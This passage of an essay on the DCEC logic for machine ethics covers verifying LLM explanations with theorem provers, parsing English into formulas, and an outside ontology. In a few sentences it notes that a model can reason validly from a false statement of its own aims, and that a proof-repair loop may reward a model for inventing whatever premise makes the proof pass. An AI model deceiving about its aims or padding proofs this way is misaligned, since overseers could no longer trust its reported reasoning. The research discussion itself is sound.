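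In *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive "Reasoning" from LLMs*, lab members Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) pitched a project on such reasoning to IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They list DCEC among the advanced systems for research on their software platform. A logic checker is well suited to catching defective reasoning, since it can find a step that doesn't follow. Deceptive reasoning is harder to catch, because a model can argue validly from a false statement about its own aims.

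An explanation can be logically valid without showing how a person or model reached the conclusion, as experiments by Farjami and colleagues illustrate. They asked language models to formalize explanations of ethical and other conclusions and sent the results to a theorem prover. When a proof failed, the model received the failed step and rewrote the explanation, up to three times. The best combination of model and logic produced a verified explanation in 80 of 103 cases. In the cases that needed rewriting, the proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the repaired explanation. The models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, were already old in 2026. Newer ones would probably produce more valid proofs, but those proofs would have the same limitation.

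The 2025 study of metacognition in language models avoided the difficulty by testing the models with a game in which their own reports didn't count. A test of intentions could also rely on behavior, varying the situation until a harmful aim and a harmless one would lead to different actions.

A verifier can check three of the formal clauses, on prohibitions (F1), net good (F2) and harmful means (F4), from a model of the scene, without information about intentions. So a language model could propose actions, and a separate prover could reject those that fail one of these clauses. This would stop the push in the trolley case. It wouldn't distinguish the car that hits the dog reluctantly from the one that enjoys it. That difference may matter little in a single collision, but it matters a good deal for predicting the next one.

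### From English to formulas

A filter of this kind needs formulas, but the proposals, rules and reports it must check are usually in ordinary language. The RAIR Lab lists a parser that converts controlled English into DCEC\* formulas in real time. Controlled English has a restricted vocabulary and grammar, which removes most ambiguity. The lab also lists a parser for ordinary English as "coming soon". It is developing a dataset that pairs formulas with English sentences and records some of the proofs that connect them. The newest publication the lab lists beside these tools is from 2014.

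Ambiguity is a serious obstacle for an intensional logic. "The nurse believes that the patient in bed 4 is allergic" can mean that the nurse has a belief about whoever is in bed 4, or that the nurse has a belief about Ann, who happens to be there. The first reading puts the description inside the belief operator, and the second puts it outside. A translator that picks the wrong reading reintroduces the mistake in the knife example, and the prover can't detect it.

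Language models can handle far more varied English than a controlled grammar can. Nobody appears to have published a language-model translator into DCEC, but *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares models on a related task, turning legal texts into rules that allow exceptions and mark obligation, prohibition and permission. These rules are flat, with no nested beliefs, so they are an easier target than DCEC.

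Farjami and colleagues compared four target logics: first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two dyadic logics. Of their 103 problems, 47 involve reasoning typical of bioethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal isn't an autonomous choice, so the reason to treat stands. Standard deontic logic had the highest success rate. First-order logic led to fewer malformed formulas but also fewer verified explanations, and the dyadic logics led to malformed formulas more often.

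This has two consequences for DCEC. First, the most successful logic was one that fails on Chisholm's paradox, so a logic's usefulness on ordinary problems doesn't depend on avoiding the paradoxes. Second, DCEC formulas include an agent, a moment and often several nested operators, so a model has more chances to make a mistake with them than with formulas in any of the four logics tested.

A proof also can't confirm that the translation was faithful. When the explanation about the feverish patient failed, the model's output called for adding a clear link between the patient's lack of competence and the obligation to treat, which is the moral question at issue. A loop that rewards a model for supplying whatever premise completes the proof may settle that question without anyone considering it.

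### Outside the lab

Researchers elsewhere have mostly criticized particular applications. Braüner objected to the model of false belief, and the Utrecht group disputed the claims about the Nao robots. They have published less criticism of DCEC as a general foundation for machine ethics, possibly because few people outside the lab and its collaborators have built on its rules.

The most substantial outside use of the calculus is an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura 2020) presents the Deontic Cognitive Event Ontology, whose structure follows DCEC\*. The ontology has four parts, covering events, knowledge and belief, desires and intentions, and duties. Vacura wanted software agents to be able to use structured data from the web, and describes a case study in which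 the ontology supports the navigation of a self-driving vehicle.

His changes show what an outside user found missing. He adds permission and prohibition as separate notions, and aversion as the opposite of desire. He stores the content of each mental state in its own labelled graph, so a car can record two drivers' incompatible beliefs without mixing them up. The first version was closer to DCEC\*, but after tests on several scenarios he changed some of its concepts to make it easier to use.

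Vacura also attributes to the calculus's designers a reading of O in which, if the agent believes φ, the action is obligatory for it and it knows this. On this reading, a robot that hasn't noticed the alarm has no duty to respond, so a robot could avoid duties by not looking. R14 avoids this result by treating the duty and the belief as separate premises.

Vacura makes the calculus's rules of inference optional to keep the ontology light. Users can add them in a rule language for the web when an application needs them. This is sensible for somebody who wants a shared vocabulary, but on the designers' theory the rules give the operators their meaning. A car that has only the vocabulary can record that a cyclist believes the road is clear, but it needs rules from somewhere else to infer that the cyclist is about to pull out.
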